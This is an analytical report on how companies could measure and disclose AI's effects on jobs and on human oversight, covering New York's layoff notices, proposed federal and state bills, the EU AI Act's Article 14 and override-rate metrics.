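Of AI's impacts, the substitution of employees' work comes closest to being calculable from usage. If AI answers a million calls a year and an employee would need six minutes for each, it replaces 100,000 hours of work, or about 63 jobs at 1,600 hours a year per employee. At four minutes a call, it replaces about 42 jobs. Unlike the emissions from a litre of diesel, the minutes per call differ between call centres, and someone has to measure them before the staff leave. A standard setter could publish an average for each industry, but a bank's figure would then reflect its number of calls more than the effect on its staff.

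A count of *tokens*, the small chunks of text that AI models read and write and by which many suppliers bill, would measure AI use but would be a poor measure of AI substitution. A million tokens might replace days of someone's work or none at all. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* uses kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per million tokens, but it acknowledges that different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens and that tokens track the quality of the work only loosely.

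Even with an agreed unit, the figure depends on how it is estimated. The same paper estimates the emissions of an imaginary finance company that spends $100,000 a year on AI. The estimate is 13.4 tonnes based on spending, 9.1 based on token counts and broad averages, and 5.4 based on more detailed factors that account for the region. Using Google's published figures as a stand-in for the supplier's own data gives 4.5 tonnes.

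Oversight rates cannot be meaningfully added up across sites or companies. Suppose staff at one site catch 900 of 1,000 wrong address changes, and staff at another catch 5 of 10 wrongly blocked accounts. The company's overall rate is about 90%, which hides the second site's 50% rate. A reader also cannot calculate the combined rate for two companies in a chain from their separate rates. If an AI supplier and a bank would each catch 80% of errors alone, together they catch 96% if their misses are unrelated, but only 80% if they miss the same errors.

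Incident counts can be added across companies, but the total depends on whether AI developers or the companies using their systems do the counting. If one faulty update makes an AI system quote wrong balances at 40 banks, the banks might report 40 incidents between them, while the developer might report one.

Carbon accounting also has an outside total that reported figures should match. Reichelstein notes that everyone's direct emissions, minus removals, add up to the net amount entering the atmosphere. Employment statistics might provide a rough equivalent for jobs, but there is no equivalent for oversight.

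### Passing the figure along with the product

Some accountants want to get rid of scope 3 and have each seller pass its emissions on to the buyer. Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna proposed this in 2021 under the name *E-liabilities*. Trellis' *Meet the Oxford professor who wants to tear down Scope 3 accounting* explains it with a steel car part. A mine measures its own emissions and transfers a share with each load of ore. The steelmaker adds its own and passes on a share with each batch of steel, and so on down the chain.

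In a made-up example, the ore for a tonne of steel carries 100 kilograms of emissions and the steelmaker adds 1,900, so the finished steel carries 2,000. A parts maker that uses a tenth of the steel takes on 200 kilograms, adds 30 of its own and passes on 230. Each kilogram has one owner at a time, so none is counted twice. The E-liability Institute's *What is E-liability?* compares the method to value-added tax.

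Reichelstein sees a second advantage in using suppliers' actual emissions. If a supplier cuts its emissions, the buyer's figure falls at once, whereas an industry average would barely move. The chemical company BASF calculates footprints for more than 40,000 products and licenses its software to suppliers so that they use the same method.

WRI, which helps run the rival GHG Protocol, objects in *E-Ledgers vs. GHG Protocol Approaches to Emissions Reporting* that companies could use e-ledgers to hand responsibility to their customers, and that the method needs every company in a chain to take part. One trial at a tyre company covered four of 200 raw materials. The method is still being tested, and Carbon Measures (2026), a business coalition that supports it, announced its first in-country pilot, in Singapore, in November.

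Applying the method strictly to jobs would leave no employer with any losses to report, which is absurd. The contractor would transfer its 150 lost jobs to the bank, which would then have 200 to pass on to its own customers. Each of the bank's two million account holders would take on a ten-thousandth of a lost job. According to WRI, companies following the GHG Protocol pass on information about their emissions but keep responsibility for them. The contractor could likewise tell the bank about its 150 lost jobs and still report them itself.

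An AI supplier is in a weaker position than the contractor, because it mostly doesn't know what its product replaced. Information about jobs starts with the deployer, whereas carbon information starts with the mine and passes down the supply chain. When a customer reaches a model through a cloud company, the model's developer can't see the traffic. The supplier could pass on what it knows about the system itself, such as its error rates in tests, known faults and recent changes.

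Experience with emissions suggests that suppliers won't report the impacts of their AI unprompted. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, Google is the only developer of leading models to publish emissions per prompt, and its figure is a median for one consumer app, so business customers can't use it to work out their own emissions. Yet suppliers have a motive to publish energy data, because outside benchmarks can overstate a model's energy use by 4 to 20 times, and they have no such motive to list known faults. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) recommends that buyers write environmental disclosure into their contracts. A similar clause on faults and job losses could work well for a bank whose call-centre contractor depends on its business, but less well with a developer that has thousands of customers.

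### AI the buyer doesn't know about

A bank can't count AI use it doesn't know about. Software companies add AI features to products their customers already use, and people who sell services may use AI without mentioning it. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) interviewed and surveyed freelancers and found that the most common practice was to reveal AI use only when a client asked. Three people, 7% of the group, said they wouldn't disclose it at all. The sample is small, and contractors with legal departments may behave differently, but the finding suggests that a bank can often learn about AI use by asking.

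A rule that companies report only the AI they know about would therefore reward those that don't ask their suppliers. Requiring companies to trace all AI in their supply chains would be unworkable, since large companies can have up to 100,000 suppliers. A practical minimum would cover operations a company has outsourced, such as its call centre or claims handling, and leave out suppliers of incidental goods and services, such as envelope printing.

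Some suppliers still won't answer. Companies fill such gaps in their emissions data with industry averages, but no such averages exist for AI substitution. Glenk mentions a better model from Catena-X, an industry association that requires its members to disclose how much of a footprint comes from suppliers' own data. The bank could likewise report 150 jobs lost at contractors that received 70% of its outsourcing budget, and state that the other contractors had not replied. Readers would know that the true number could be higher.

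### Splitting the duties

EU law already divides some duties between developers and deployers, but for other purposes. For example, developers of general-purpose models must document the models' energy consumption. *Unmitigated?* points out that the AI Act's disclosure duties consist of notices to individuals and technical documents for regulators, and don't require companies to report the AI risks they face or create.

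For corporate reporting, the simplest principle is that whoever can observe a fact reports it.

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| AI substitution | Nothing it can count reliably | Jobs or hours on its payroll, with contractors on a separate line |
| Human oversight | Error rates in tests and known weaknesses | Who checks the AI's work and what they catch |
| AI incidents | Faults that affect several customers | Harm to its own customers and staff |

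Contracts that divide liability for AI shouldn't change which company reports its impacts. Partnership on AI suggests that companies explain how their contracts and indemnities divide this liability, which is useful to investors. But if a supplier's AI gives a bank's callers wrong balances, the bank should report it even if the supplier has agreed to pay for any damage.

The outsourced call centre is still hard to assign because the contractor deploys the AI, but the callers are the bank's customers. When the AI makes an error, the contractor sees it in its logs and the bank receives the complaint, so both may report the same incident. If they gave it a shared reference number, a regulator could count it once.

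## Measuring work taken over by AI

A company that knows whose jobs to count still has to decide what it means for AI to take over a job. Employers, legislators and journalists use "replaced by AI" to refer to at least five different quantities.

### One insurer, five figures

A hypothetical insurer starts the year with 1,000 claims handlers, who each work 1,600 hours a year, and gives its routine claims to an AI system. During the year it lays off 40 handlers. Another 90 resign or retire, and it hires only 30 people to replace them. It also drops a plan to create 50 new posts for an expected 5% increase in claims. The AI system does tasks that would have taken staff 320,000 hours. Of the 900 handlers employed at the end of the year, 600 spend part of their time checking the system's proposals.

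| What the insurer counts | Figure |
|---|---|
| Layoffs | 40 people |
| Posts left unfilled | 60 posts |
| Slower hiring | 50 planned posts never created |
| Hours of tasks moved to AI | 320,000 hours, or 200 full-time jobs |
| Jobs redesigned | 600 people |

All five figures are accurate. The 40, the 60 and the 50 add up to 150, the difference between the 1,050 handlers the insurer would have employed and the 900 it has. The hours figure is higher, equivalent to 200 jobs, because staff spend 80,000 hours, or 50 jobs' worth of time, checking the AI's work. Adding the 150 to the 200 would count the same work twice.

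Hours match the definition of AI substitution best, since they measure work. Layoffs are easy to count, but they depend heavily on staff turnover. If 250 handlers had left voluntarily, the insurer could have shrunk to 900 without laying off anyone, and it would have reported zero layoffs even though AI had taken over the same amount of work.

Hours are hard to use as a measure because someone has to time the tasks beforehand and also decide which of the AI's tasks people would have done at all. Suppose the system also checks 1,050,000 claims for fraud, and each check would take staff six minutes. That is 105,000 hours. If handlers used to check one claim in 50, only 2,100 of those hours replaced anybody's work.

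Redesigned jobs are even harder to measure, because the number depends on how much a job has to change before it counts as redesigned. The 600 handlers may care a great deal about the change, but nobody has lost a job, and a reader can't tell from the number whether the work got better or worse.

### The comparison no company can observe

AI substitution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without AI. The insurer can count its 900 handlers, but it has to assume how many it would have employed without AI, and its estimate of substitution changes a lot with that assumption.

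| Without AI, the insurer would have | Handlers | Jobs lost to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Followed its plan to grow | 1,050 | 150 |
| Kept its staff level | 1,000 | 100 |
| Moved 80 posts to a cheaper country | 920 | 20 |
| Cut 120 posts after losing a large client to a cheaper rival | 880 | −20 |

In the last row, AI lowered the insurer's costs enough to keep the client, so it saved 20 jobs. A manager could defend any of the four. A staffing forecast from before the AI arrived would help to choose between them. So would a staggered launch in which some randomly chosen offices get the system six months before the rest. Even that comparison would miss decisions that head office makes for every office at once, such as a hiring freeze.

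Layoffs can also have more than one cause. Suppose a fall in premiums forces the insurer to cut 40 jobs, and it picks claims handlers because the AI can cover for them. Without AI, it would have cut 40 salespeople instead. AI determined who lost their jobs but not how many people did. Whether those 40 layoffs count as AI substitution depends entirely on how the question is worded.

### New York's question on layoff notices

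New York was the first US state to ask employers whether layoffs were related to AI. Its Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) law requires companies with 50 or more employees to give notice before laying off at least 25 people, or a third of the workforce, at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul announced in January 2025 that the notices would cover AI. Within days, Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned that employers might be reluctant to admit AI's role.

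Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it also has to name the technology.

No employer ticked the box for AI-related layoffs on New York's layoff notices in the first 11 months, through the end of January 2026, according to Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, a summary of reporting by WIRED. The state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* The employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that all three had discussed adopting AI tools. The total was still zero in May, according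 to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), a review of the first year. No newer count seems to have appeared.

None of the 162 New York employers ticked the box for automation. Either AI caused no mass layoffs in the state or employers didn't report them. Luck alone could explain the zero only if AI layoffs were rare. If one employer in 20 had such a layoff and reported it, the chance that none of the 162 would report one is about 1 in 4,000. If one in 100 did, the chance is about 1 in 5. But the box covers every kind of automation, including warehouse robots and self-service tills, so a rate near zero is hard to believe.

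The form probably explains part of the result. National Law Review notes that employers may not know whether they have to answer the question, because the labour department added it without changing the law. They may also be unsure whether their AI counts as "technological innovation", and whether it has to be the only cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer interviewed in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), expects little from the question until the state gives clear guidance.

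Even if every employer had answered honestly, the question would still have been too narrow. The imaginary insurer's 60 unfilled posts and 50 cancelled ones would never appear on a layoff notice. Its 40 layoffs wouldn't either if 20 happened at each of two large offices.

Other states are now trying firmer versions of New York's question. California's SB 951, signed on 30 September 2026, adds the disclosure to the state's layoff-notice law. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the bill leaves the size thresholds and penalties unchanged. It takes effect in July 2027, and the state will publish quarterly summaries. Connecticut's law, in force since October, also ties layoff notices to AI and other technological change. If employers in both states still report nothing, the unclear status of New York's question will seem a weak explanation for the lack of reports there.

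### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Employers are much more forthcoming in public. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the job cuts US employers announce and records the reasons they give. The table combines totals from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, with AI figures from Giella and from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

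| Announced job cuts | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| Other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% |

AI's share quadrupled partly because cuts for other reasons halved. The number attributed to AI rose by 160%, which is still a large increase.

The monthly figures are erratic. Employers attributed 20,992 job cuts to AI in November 2026, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The amount of work done by AI can't have grown that much in a month. The count is based on announcements, some of which cover cuts planned years ahead. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. If the count includes that whole plan, the November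 figure contains job losses spread over about four years, some of which may never happen.

Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, noted that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI. That may mean that AI is taking over work in more industries, or only that companies in more industries now find AI an acceptable reason to give.

National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) includes two further estimates. The pollster Gallup surveyed people who had lost their jobs, and the layoff tracker SkillSyncer looked for any mention of AI as a contributing cause.

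| Who names the cause | Result |
|---|---|
| Employers on New York's form, to January 2026 | 0 of more than 750 notices |
| Laid-off workers, published June 2026 | 1% gave AI as the primary reason |
| Employers' announcements counted by Challenger, January–November 2026 | 21% of job cuts |
| Layoffs tracked by SkillSyncer, to 1 July 2026 | 56% of 267 events mentioned AI or automation |

These figures cover different people and periods, so some disagreement is expected, but a range from 0% to 56% reflects differences in the questions more than the effects of AI. Asking whether AI was the *primary* reason sets a much stricter test than asking whether it was a *contributing* one. Workers may also not know that software prompted a reorganization two levels above them, and Gallup acknowledged that its figure could understate indirect effects. This is the measurement divergence that Berg and colleagues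 found in ESG ratings, with the added problem that the raw facts are in doubt.

### Telling the state one thing and investors another

An employer may avoid mentioning AI on a state form but boast about it to shareholders. The delivery company UPS gave similarly conflicting accounts within days in early 2024. Its chief executive told investors that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history, and gave the example of salespeople who no longer had to consult pricing experts. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly linked it to the layoffs, according to Fortune (2024).

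Staff, unions and local officials read layoff notices, so an employer that ticks the AI box gains nothing and risks its reputation. Employers have more reason to mention AI to investors, who hope for lower costs. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, used a shareholder letter to credit AI with a cut from about 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. A company with falling sales has a further reason to mention AI, because adopting new technology sounds better than losing customers. The figure from the form is therefore probably too low, while figures from announcements could be too high or too low.

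Both statements can also be true, because they are often about different things. In June 2026, the software company Oracle told the SEC that its use of AI "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". Its headcount had fallen by about 21,000 in a year, but the filing didn't attribute a specific part of that decline to AI. A company can believe that AI lets it employ fewer people overall without knowing whether AI caused it to close one office in Albany.

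Some layoffs are hard to classify even for a company with no reason to hide anything. HubSpot, another software company, laid off about 660 people and said that AI-related efficiencies had not driven the decision. It also said that its new focus on AI meant it had to move faster, according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. AI is therefore part of the reason for the layoffs, even if it does none of the laid-off employees' work.

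### What the federal bills would ask

Two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner, want numbers instead of a tick. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), bill S. 3108, would apply to listed companies and federal agencies. The labour department would have 180 days to write rules on which private companies to add. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, every employer covered would report four numbers for its US operations:

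- people it laid off because AI replaced or automated their functions;
- people it hired because it had introduced AI;
- posts that someone held in the previous quarter and that it has decided not to fill because of AI;
- people it is retraining because of AI.

In each case, the effect must be "substantially due" to AI, which the bill does not define. Employers would also give their industry code, and the department could ask for more information. It would publish the results and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end. The bill contains no penalty for employers that don't report.

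Representative Steven Horsford, a Democrat, introduced a House version in June 2026 with a Democratic and a Republican colleague. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026), a draft from April, uses the same wording for what employers report. S. 3108 went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced. Neither bill has passed, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

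New York has come closer to a law. In June 2026, its legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would apply to listed companies and to businesses with more than 50 employees. The text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), requires yearly estimates of three things:

- employees whom AI displaced or whose hours it reduced;
- employees hired, or given more hours, because of AI;
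- posts left unfilled because of AI.

Companies would also describe their human oversight of AI. Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill, and she appears not to have announced a decision as of early December. If she signs, the first reports are due on 1 March 2027.

Legislators have used several different tests of causation, even within one state.

| Measure | How AI must be involved | Status |
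|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff form | "Contributed" | In use |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | "In full or in part" | Awaiting the governor |
| New York's proposed automation displacement protection act | "In whole or in substantial part" | Proposed |
| S. 3108 and the House text | "Substantially due" | In Congress |

Two employers with identical facts could report different numbers even if both used the same test. An insurer squeezed by falling premiums would report no AI layoffs if its lawyer read "substantially" as "mainly", but 40 if its lawyer read it as "more than trivially". "In part" is easier to satisfy, but it covers nearly everything, since few large reorganizations in 2026 will have been entirely unrelated to AI.

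The definitions also treat some plausible cases differently.

| Case | S. 3108 | AI Labor Information Act |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer decides to let AI do the work of a post that has been empty for six months | Not counted | Counted |
| It cancels 50 posts it had planned to create | Not counted | Not counted |
| It moves staff from five days a week to four because AI does the rest | Not counted | Counted |
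| It lays off staff to pay for AI that does different work | Probably not counted | Unclear |
| A downturn forces the layoffs, and AI determines who goes | Depends on "substantially" | Counted |

Neither text requires a number for the 320,000 hours of work that moved to AI, and neither would count the 50 cancelled posts, because both cover only posts that somebody once held. A fast-growing company could give most of its new work to AI and report nothing. The sponsor's memo for the New York bill, reproduced in Smith Moses' *Businesses Must Report AI Hiring*, recognizes that AI may discourage future hiring instead of causing layoffs, but the bill covers this only when an existing post falls vacant.

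New York's text has further gaps. It combines displaced employees and those with shorter hours in one estimate, so an insurer that lays off 40 people and cuts 200 others' hours by one a week could report 240. It doesn't define AI or specify whether a multinational counts only its staff in New York. It sets a penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to report but specifies none for a poor estimate. The labour department would have to write standard forms, which could fill many of these gaps.

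### Whether AI that helps workers also replaces them

David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them. He expects the New York data to be inconsistent because the bill doesn't separate the two effects. The Business Council of New York State also opposes the bill in *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, describing the annual report as "intensive".

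Kertai is right that the data would be inconsistent, but separating the two effects wouldn't help much. At the imaginary insurer, AI drafts decisions but doesn't do anyone's whole job. Handlers work faster, so 900 people can handle claims that would have needed 1,050. The AI system is a productivity tool for each handler, but it has replaced 150 posts across the insurer. Which effect dominates depends mostly on whether the company uses the extra capacity to do more work or to employ fewer people, and it can't tell that by looking at the tool.

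Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues that without a precise and standardized way to measure AI's effects across companies, the totals could lead legislators to the wrong conclusions. He suggests that the state work with AI developers, who can see how people use their systems. That would be faster than an annual survey and would bypass employers' reluctance. But developers' data could show that insurers use AI to draft claims decisions without showing whether any insurer employs fewer people as a result.

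### Estimating the effect without asking for a cause

Economists with payroll or hiring records can study AI's effect on jobs by comparing groups that AI should affect differently, without asking anyone why jobs were cut. Suppose that over two years the number of claims handlers fell by 8% at 100 insurers that adopted AI early, and by 3% at 100 that didn't. If the two groups would otherwise have shrunk at the same rate, AI accounts for the 5-point difference, or 50 jobs at an insurer with 1,000 handlers.

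This estimate includes unfilled posts and slower hiring, which are missing from the layoff notices, and it doesn't depend on what companies admit. But it assumes the two groups of insurers were otherwise alike. Insurers that were already in trouble may have adopted AI first to save money, which would make its effect look too large. Early adopters may also have taken business from the others, in which case AI also caused some of the 3% and the estimate is too small.

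According to 中财网, several studies have found no mass unemployment from AI so far, but they link its adoption by large companies to relatively more layoffs and find a bigger effect on people early in their careers. A measure based on layoffs can miss some of that effect, because a company that only hires fewer 22-year-olds lays nobody off and has no layoff notice to file.

This research can't provide a figure for a single company, because the 5-point difference is an average. The true effect may have been 150 jobs at one insurer and zero at another. Researchers also need to know which companies adopted AI, when, and for which work. Payroll records don't contain that information, but companies can supply it.

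### Facts a company could report

A disclosure standard could therefore leave the cause out and ask for the facts from which other people estimate it. For the insurer's claims handlers, these would look like this:

| | Figure |
|---|---|
| Handlers at the start of the year | 1,000 |
| Hired | 30 |
| Laid off | 40 |
| Resigned or retired | 90 |
| Handlers at the end of the year | 900 |
| Claims settled, previous year | 1,000,000 |
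| Claims settled, this year | 1,050,000 |

Two accountants working separately from the payroll would get the same staff figures, which can also be checked against one another, since 1,000 plus 30, minus 40 and 90, must equal 900. The accountants would not agree on an answer to the question "how many of these losses were substantially due to AI?" The claims figures matter because an insurer that had lost a tenth of its customers might also have 900 handlers. Here, assuming that staff numbers changed at the start of the year, claims per handler rose from 1,000 a year to about 1,167, so a lack of work doesn't explain the drop in staff.

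The standard would also need to include hours paid, which would reveal a move from five days a week to four, and a separate count of entry-level hires, which would show whether the company had stopped taking on beginners. Contractors' jobs would go on their own line. The company should also state which tasks it gave to AI and from what date. Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-data company Lightcast similarly advise employers that a plan that cites AI must name the work it changes (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

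Occupation is the most important detail to require. S. 3108 would require only an industry code, which shows that the employer is an insurer but not whether the lost jobs were in claims handling or sales. Companies would have to use a national list of occupations, because insurers use different titles for the same job, such as "claims handler" and "customer resolution associate". Even then, the 600 people who now check the AI's work might keep their old occupation code, so most redesigned jobs would not show up in the data.

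Companies may object that publishing hiring figures by occupation reveals their plans to competitors, and in a small office the figures could identify individuals. Both are reasons to publish figures for broad occupational groups and send the detail to a statistics agency. S. 3108 already allows the labour department to collect the answers it requires through an existing survey, which would suit headcounts better than opinions about why they changed.

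| Metric | Validity | Comparability | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs attributed to AI | Low: misses unfilled posts and slower hiring | Low: employers judge causes differently | Low: the employer chooses the cause |
| Hours of tasks moved to AI | Highest, if someone timed the tasks beforehand | Low until companies time tasks in the same way | Low: the employer estimates the time saved |
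| Headcount, hires and leavers by occupation | High for changes in staffing, low for AI substitution | High, with common codes and boundaries | Fairly high: payroll records exist for other purposes |

The insurer could publish its own estimate of 320,000 hours if it explained how it timed the tasks and kept the estimate separate from the staff figures. A union that distrusted the timing could then work from the 900 and the 1,050,000. The insurer shouldn't label its drop of 100 handlers "jobs replaced by AI", because the true number could be 150 or 20, depending on what it would have done without AI.

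## Measuring human oversight of AI

If an insurer reports that 600 claims handlers check its AI's proposals, that number doesn't show whether they catch nearly all of the AI's errors or hardly any. The claims system records a change when a handler corrects a wrong proposal, but an error nobody notices leaves the same record as a correct decision. Any metric of human oversight has to account for these unnoticed errors, because they matter most and the company's data doesn't identify them.

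### Being present, being able to act, and catching errors

Companies use "human oversight" to mean at least three things: that a person is present in the process, that she has the power to intervene, or that she would notice when the AI proposes something wrong. An employee who has to click "approve" on every proposal meets the first definition. She meets the second if she can also reject a proposal without asking a manager and has time to read the file. Meeting these two definitions doesn't show that she meets the third.

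Human presence is the easiest aspect of oversight to describe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms: a person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall results. Developers can also estimate presence on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions by *AI agents*, systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by running code or sending emails. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic's own model made these judgements, and it couldn't see any checks that customers made afterwards.

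The EU's AI Act goes further and requires the power to intervene. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
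- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

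A company could meet every item on this list and still have reviewers who miss most errors. The word "effectively" gives a regulator grounds to object, but the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or a way to measure it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the duty on automation bias, which is to enable awareness of it. A reviewer who knows about the bias may still have it. ESG raters would probably agree easily on a checklist like this, since they disagree less about policies than about outcomes.

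### How much people review, and for how long

The *share of outputs reviewed* measures presence. If handlers open every file and approve each one within four seconds, the insurer reports 100%.

Reviewing a smaller share of outputs can even go with better oversight if people review the right ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's outputs but only 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second gave better signals about which outputs were doubtful.

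A standard would also have to define what counts as an output. An agent that settles an insurance claim might take 40 steps, from opening the file to ordering the payment. A handler who approves only the payment has reviewed 100% of outputs if the standard counts claims, but 2.5% if it counts steps.

*Time per review* is a slightly better indicator of the quality of the checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects with usable results. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

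Some of that difference arises because fixing a defect takes time, so longer reviews are partly a result of catching errors, not only a cause of it. Review time also depends on the software. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned screen helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A company that installed it would report shorter reviews even though the quality of its oversight had not changed.

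Tracking what reviewers do on screen could be an even worse measure of oversight. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study weren't typing for about 62% of their time on tasks where they resolved the defect, and about 43% on tasks where they didn't. They may have been reading or thinking, but monitoring software would have logged them as idle. Asking reviewers how well they did is not much help either. In 34 of 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

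### Why an override rate is ambiguous

The *override rate* is the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is cheap to report because most software already logs these decisions. Three quantities determine it:

- *e*, the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong;
- *d*, the share of those errors that reviewers catch;
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override.

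The override rate is then *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*. The first term is errors caught and the second is false alarms. The errors that nobody catches, *e* × (1 − *d*), don't appear in it.

Suppose that handlers at three insurers each review 10,000 proposals.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (*e*) | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Share of errors caught (*d*) | 30% | 75% | 30% |
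| Correct proposals wrongly overridden (*f*) | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Errors caught | 300 | 300 | 120 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| **Override rate** | **3%** | **3%** | **3%** |
| Uncaught errors | 700 (7%) | 100 (1%) | 280 (2.8%) |

All three report 3%, but A lets through seven times as many errors as B, and most of C's overrides make correct decisions worse.

A change in one company's override rate over time is also ambiguous. If A's supplier halves the AI's error rate and the handlers still catch 30% of errors, the override rate falls to 1.5% and uncaught errors fall to 3.5% of proposals. The override rate also falls to 1.5% if the AI doesn't change but the handlers get careless and catch only 15% of errors, and then uncaught errors rise to 8.5% of proposals.

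*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with AI agents on public projects. When the agent wrote nearly all of the final code, 65.0% of the code it had produced survived, compared with 55.9% when people and agents both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival rate could mean better-targeted code or less scrutiny.

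An insurer could learn more by having a second team recheck a random sample of approved proposals. The team would find that about 72 in every 1,000 were wrong at A and about 10 at B. Rechecking works well when errors are fairly common and someone can establish the right answer. But if only one approved proposal in 10,000 is wrong, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain no errors.

### Approving and interrupting AI agents

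Many AI agents work through long tasks without producing one discrete output that a person can approve or reject, so a company might instead report *interventions per unit of use*. Data from AI coding tools suggest that this figure depends heavily on what counts as an intervention.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The product's override rate is therefore 3% or 39%, depending on which decisions are counted. Anthropic suspects that many users approve individual requests by reflex, though most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

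Baumann and colleagues found a similar spread. Programmers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (the agent's stretches of work between user messages). They pushed back in another 45.7%, mostly by correcting the agent or reporting failures. A company could truthfully report an intervention rate of about 5% or about 50%, depending on whether it counted pushback.

Experience affects the figures too. In Anthropic's February data, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions and interrupted it in 5% of turns. Among the most experienced users, the figures were over 40% and around 9%. These users seem to have moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop). They oversee the agent less than beginners do if oversight is measured by approvals, but more if it is measured by interruptions.

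Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic used its model to classify half a million of them. In 32%, users wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. A combined count of these interruptions measures how people work with the tool, which is useful to its designers but is little evidence of whether anyone catches its mistakes.

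### California's disengagement reports

One regulator has already tried a standardized count of human interventions. Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report *disengagements*, occasions when a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or another concern. Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in the year to 30 November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

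The reports have a legal definition, a common reporting period and a natural denominator in miles driven, which is more than any AI oversight metric has. Yet the DMV warns that they are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They leave out simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, and cars that have moved from testing to commercial deployment. A company can therefore make its record look better by doing its hardest tests elsewhere.

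Even on the same roads, the number of disengagements depends on how cautious the drivers are. If one company tells its drivers to take over at every school crossing and another tells them to wait until the car does something wrong, the first will report more disengagements per mile even if the cars are identical. In the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules, the California DMV explains that it dropped the reports because they covered precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Some commenters had also wanted to avoid the burden of reporting routine takeovers.

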